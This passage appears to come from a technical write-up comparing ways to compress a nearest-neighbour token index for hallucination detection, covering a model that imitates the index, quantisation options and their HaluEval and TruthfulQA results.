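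$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, p_{\text{mem}}\bigr) - (1-\beta)\,\log p_{\text{mem}}(x)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's probabilities, $p_{\text{mem}}$, are from those of the neighbours, $p_{\text{kNN}}$. The second rewards the model for predicting the token $x$ that came next. Wei and colleagues weighted the two terms equally.

At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up about 14 GB, or 0.07 bytes per token of the Pile. A smaller version trained on biology data imitated the index fairly closely, with the same most likely token for 86.6% of 1,024 samples. Those samples came from its training data, so agreement on new text could be lower.

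The main drawback of replacing the index with a model that imitates it is losing the passages. A person can use the index to see the text behind a score, but the model gives only probabilities, which may themselves be wrong. It also gives no distances, so it could replace neighbour agreement but not the neighbourhood check, unless it were trained to predict distance instead. Mahalanobis distance, which summarises the stored examples by their average and spread, keeps a distance but also loses the passages.

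Wei and colleagues included two tests related to hallucination, and neither result is encouraging. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether an answer contains a hallucination, giving Pythia-6.9B a memory of equal size raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 44.6%, still below the 50% or so expected from guessing yes or no. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, adding the memory slightly lowered the score at all three model sizes tested, as would be expected if the neighbours repeat popular errors.

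### The options compared

The table assumes 768-number embeddings and four bytes of text per token. The two-stage figure includes the text and a coarse index with 64-byte codes. The last column refers to tests that use the training corpus.

| Option | Bytes per token | What it loses | Tested for hallucination detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding for every token | 3,072 | Nothing | No |
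| Half precision | 1,536 | Almost nothing | No |
| Four-bit codes | 392 | A little accuracy in distances | No |
| One-bit codes | 104 | Small differences in meaning | No |
| Product quantisation | 64 | Accuracy, especially for rare tokens | No |
| Product quantisation with 40% of entries merged | about 38 | Also the neighbour count, unless stored | No |
| Product quantisation with a 64-token stride | 1 | Also the best-placed windows | No |
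| Coarse index, then exact distances | about 5 | Passages that the first stage misses | Not with distances; RETAIN has a trained model read the passages |
| Compressed exact-text index | about 1.8 | Paraphrases and other names | Yes, but with larger suffix arrays |
| Model that imitates the index | about 0.07 | Distances and the passages themselves | Only as an addition to a model, which scored below chance on HaluEval |
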